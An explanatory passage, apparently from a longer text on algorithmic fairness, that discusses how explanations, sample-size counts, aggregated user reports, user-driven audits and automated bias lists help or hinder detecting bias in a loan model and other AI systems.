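Once the officer has seen low recent income count against one hotel worker, she will expect it to count against others. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, examined how reliable such expectations are. They used a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and SHAP scores that they had rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. In one positive sentence, the word "memorable" scored 0.48 and the word "for" scored −0.02. It is tempting to conclude that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores words like "for". Zhou and colleagues turned each of these conclusions into a rule that predicts a range of scores, and then calculated how often the rule held:

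> validity = words whose score is in the predicted range ÷ all words the rule covers

The first rule, that any word more positive than "memorable" should score at least 0.48, had a validity of 3.1%. Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1 to raise this to 90%, and we learn little more from the wider range than that positive words seldom count against a positive verdict. The rule that words like "for" score between −0.05 and 0.05 had a validity of 64%.

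Reading more explanations should help, and Zhou and colleagues simulated this with procedures that imitate different readers. One reader starts with beliefs about how the model works and adjusts them a little. Another has no such beliefs and predicts that future scores will fall in the range she has mostly seen so far. The table gives the average validity of their rules when the program chose the sentences at random:

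| Explanations read | Reader with beliefs: positive words | Reader with beliefs: words like "for" | Reader without beliefs: positive words | Reader without beliefs: words like "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 58% | 45% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 56% | 75% | 84% |
| 30 | 66% | 57% | 82% | 86% |

The reader without beliefs improves, though partly because her predictions become vaguer. The reader with beliefs hardly improves at all. This is partly built into the simulation, because for words like "for", her original belief makes up half of her prediction however many explanations she reads. No people took part, and real people may be more willing to change their minds. Still, the practitioner in Balayn and colleagues' study who took every further picture as confirmation behaved much like this reader.

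Careful work gives only somewhat better results. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing a set of nine rules with a purpose-built tool. The rules held for 89.4% of words in new sentences, but they allowed such wide ranges of scores that a randomly chosen score would have satisfied them about 74% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues apply the lesson to lending. If an applicant's gender heavily influenced one decision, we may suspect that the model discriminates, and if it had almost no influence, we may feel somewhat reassured. In both cases, they consider a single explanation exploratory and hold that claims about a model's fairness need a whole population of cases. For the hotel workers, we can add that the bank could not learn how many good borrowers it turns away from even a complete account of how the model uses recent income.

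### How many cases one officer needs

To find out whether the model is wrong more often about hotel workers, the officer has to compare error rates. Suppose the true rates are 20% for hotel workers and 10% for others. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard approximation is

> cases per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

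where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. She therefore needs about 200 hotel workers and 200 other applicants, and has to know the right decision for each of them. If she handles ten applications a day and one in twenty comes from a hotel worker, it will take her 400 working days to meet 200 of them.

The number of cases she needs depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the model were wrong about half of all hotel workers, roughly 20 cases per group would be enough. If it were wrong about 12% of them instead of 10%, she would need about 3,800. So one person who keeps careful records could find a large bias by counting, but not a moderate one.

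The officer also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Five of the 11 practitioners whom Law and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting this kind of information. One team tried two suppliers of demographic data about its customers and found in spot checks that much of the data was wrong. Explanations can partly make up for missing group data. Even without a column for occupation, the officer can search for refusals explained by low recent income and then look up where those applicants work. To calculate an error rate, however, she would also have to find the hotel workers whom the model accepted.

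Searching many groups for a pattern can also produce false alarms. If she compares 20 groups that the model treats equally, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64% (assuming the comparisons are independent). A plausible explanation can reduce this risk by giving her a reason to examine hotel workers in particular. But she then has to count new cases, because the ones that gave her the idea are bound to support it.

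An explanation can sometimes spare her most of the counting. Once she suspects that the model penalises seasonal income, she can submit two made-up applications that are identical except that the annual income is earned evenly over the year in one and mostly in summer in the other. If the model accepts the first and refuses the second, she knows that the timing of income can change its decision. She still doesn't know how often this happens to people who would have repaid, but she can give the bank's auditors a precise question to investigate.

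### Pooling reports from many users

If one officer sees too few cases to reveal a pattern, the bank can collect reports from all its officers. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports about AI systems are of limited use unless someone combines them. Its example of good practice is VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, whose staff focus more on patterns than on single reports. The article adds that the staff could have confirmed sooner who was most at risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, if they had broken down reports of it by demographic group. Many systems for reporting AI problems do not deliberately combine reports, and these seem to have had little effect.

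Combining reports may help users as well as the bank. The article cites a study by DeVos and colleagues in which people were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they didn't know how others had experienced it. An officer who sees one odd refusal may not report it unless she learns that five colleagues have seen something similar.

But reports do not measure errors directly. An error leads to a report only if someone notices it and takes the trouble to report it:

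> expected reports = cases × error rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of hotel workers and 10% of other applicants. Officers notice and report only 20% of the errors about hotel workers but 40% of those about other applicants, perhaps because they half expect a hotel worker to be a bad risk.

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Errors noticed and reported | Reports |
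|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other applicants | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 40 |
| Hotel workers | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 40 |

The bank receives 40 reports about each group and sees no sign of bias. Waiting for more data won't help, because after ten times as many cases it would expect 400 reports about each. If both error rates were 10%, the bank would receive 40 reports about other applicants and 20 about hotel workers, and might conclude that the model favours hotel workers.

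Explanations can cause the same kind of distortion, because they affect what people notice. If the bank introduced attributions that mention sex, its officers might notice errors about women that they would have missed before, and reports about women would rise even though the model had not changed. If the model instead used a proxy for sex, such as the applicant's university, reports might not rise. The bank should be careful about comparing reports from before and after it introduced explanations.

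Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, study when reports can reveal that a group suffers disproportionate harm. They set out conditions on how people report that are sufficient for drawing conclusions about the true rates of harm. Their statistical test processes reports as they arrive and corrects for the number of groups it compares. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries.

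A simple case shows why reporting behaviour matters so much:

> ratio of reports per case = ratio of error rates × ratio of reporting rates

If the bank is confident that errors about one group are at most twice as likely to be reported as errors about another, it can infer that the first group has a higher error rate when that group's reports per case are clearly more than double the other's. In the table, the reports per case are equal, so the bank could not infer that either group has a higher error rate. To estimate how often errors go unreported, it could have someone thoroughly check a random sample of decisions. This would be a small audit, so reports work best as a supplement to auditing.

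### Users who go looking for bias

Researchers have built tools that help users search for errors rather than stumble on them. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to look for harmful patterns in the output of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts. The students searched for 40 minutes, then had three weeks to discuss what they had found. They submitted 164 reports.

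The tool could show the pictures for two prompts side by side, and 74% of the reports involved a comparison between prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine, but changed their mind after seeing that those of "Indian people" were of much better quality. This is good evidence that ordinary users will compare cases when it is easy. The study doesn't show how much the tool helped, because there was no group without it. The students also saw no explanations of the image model, only the researchers' notes on why certain example pictures might be harmful.

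Those examples influenced what the students found. Students who looked at more of them reported more problems per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but their reports were often slight variations on the examples. Of the 205 tags students used to identify the affected groups, 37.1% were about race and 31.7% about gender. We can't conclude from this that the model's biases about race are worse than its biases about disability, for example, since the tags also depend on what students thought to look for. Deng and colleagues tried to counteract this by showing students which topics others had neglected. Twelve of the 45 mentioned that this encouraged them to explore something different, but the gap between topics remained large.

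Deng and colleagues also had 84 crowd workers check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found the pictures harmful. This tested how convincing the reports were, since nobody asked the checkers to generate new pictures and see whether the difference appeared again. The check may also have worked against minorities. A few reports made sense to all the researchers but not to most checkers, possibly because the students who wrote them belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. Ten industry practitioners found the reports useful but worried that a majority vote would silence the people with most to add.

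Comparing cases is harder when a system adapts to each user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems* that the usual audits make three assumptions that fail for such systems: that auditors can specify harms without observing real use, that members of a group experience the same harms, and that harms do not change over time. An audit that sends prompts to a model with no memory of the user will miss harms that develop over months of conversation.

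Cha suggests that users should be able to mark a response as harmful during the conversation and, if they wish, say why. They could also read other people's descriptions of similar problems and accept, change or reject them. All of this should be voluntary, because otherwise the people the system serves worst would have to do the most work to correct it and reveal the most about themselves.

This would probably lead to more reports, and reading about other people's experiences could help users recognise their own. But it could also encourage them to report whatever they have just read about, as Deng and colleagues' examples seem to have done. Cha considers only harms that users can identify themselves. Suppose a bank's chatbot learns to suggest smaller loans to a woman than to a man with the same income. She may be content, because she never sees what it suggests to him. To detect this kind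 of bias, the bank still has to compare conversations, or run paired tests in which only the customer's sex and history differ. Cha argues for a different approach to auditing but reports no experiment to show how well it would work.

### Judging a pattern once it has been found

Suppose the counting is finished, and the officer has a reliable table showing that the model treats two groups differently. She still has to decide whether the difference is a bias. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested how people make a judgement of this kind. They had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters per group, and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. (Some of these could be chance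 findings, since the researchers deliberately searched for differences and did not correct for repeated attempts. But when they ran 306 of the cases on two other models, the groups came out in a similar order more than 90% of the time.)

Five hundred people then compared pairs of these 306 cases, making 8,010 choices about which of the two deserved priority in a review of AI bias. Participants saw how the groups' choices differed but no explanation of why the model had made those choices. They knew that the differences were statistically significant and came from simulated characters.

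When several participants made the same comparison, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more often than they would have by chance. The size of the difference correlated with their priorities only for political views, and only weakly (0.26). They were more concerned about cases with high stakes and cases in which every member of a group made the same choice.

Their written comments help explain this. Many participants treated a difference between simulated characters as a claim about real people and judged whether it was plausible. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened of everyone, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. In another case, every non-binary character chose to make their own name tag instead of taking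 a printed one. The difference could not have been more extreme for that group, but the case ranked 276th out of 306, and one participant called the behaviour believable.

People may have recognised a bias even in a case they gave low priority, because they had to choose one case from each pair and may have considered both biased but one of them trivial. Their comments are better evidence, and suggest that people often dismiss a difference that matches a stereotype, as the man in Yuan and colleagues' interviews did. Alexander and colleagues did not test explanations, but an explanation might help a loan officer who believes that hotel workers are unreliable, by showing that the model relied on the timing of their income and not on any record of missed payments.

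### Lists of automatically detected biases

Software can also search for bias by computing many measures for many groups and flagging the suspicious ones. How it presents them affects what people go on to check. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 model developers to audit two fictional models that rated employees' performance. For every combination of gender and ethnicity, the software calculated ten measures, such as accuracy and false positive rate, and compared the results with those for everyone else. It detected 12 significant differences in each audit.

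Each participant used two versions of the software. One presented a list of the 12 detected differences, and participants could click on a group to see its other measures. The other version showed all the measures and highlighted the 12. Participants marked those that they thought deserved further investigation:

| | List | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Detected measures marked | 8.19 | 7.31 |
| Other measures marked | 0.56 | 2.25 |
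| Share of marked measures that the software had detected | 94.1% | 77.5% |

With the list, participants marked far fewer measures that the software had missed, even though the researchers had reminded them where to find the rest. The list did not save a significant amount of time, and participants were divided about which version they preferred. Some found the full display overwhelming.

Participants had sensible reasons for marking other measures. Some noticed extreme values, such as a false positive rate of 100% for the lowest performance rating. One person considered which mistakes would harm employees most, and another was suspicious of low accuracy for a group with few examples in the training data. A significance test doesn't account for the consequences of an error and often fails to detect large gaps in small groups, so people who consider measures that aren't on the list may find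 something important.

The patterns users find may also be only noise. Law and colleagues did not plant any biases, so we can't tell whether the additional measures that people marked were real problems. The list could also contain false alarms, because a test at the 5% level will flag about one in twenty of the measures with no true difference. An experiment with planted biases could show whether the longer display improves detection or only makes people mark more measures.

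Neither version would have helped with the hotel workers, because the software can compare only groups that appear in the data. A bank using such software could let its loan officers propose more groups and start recording the data needed to compare them.
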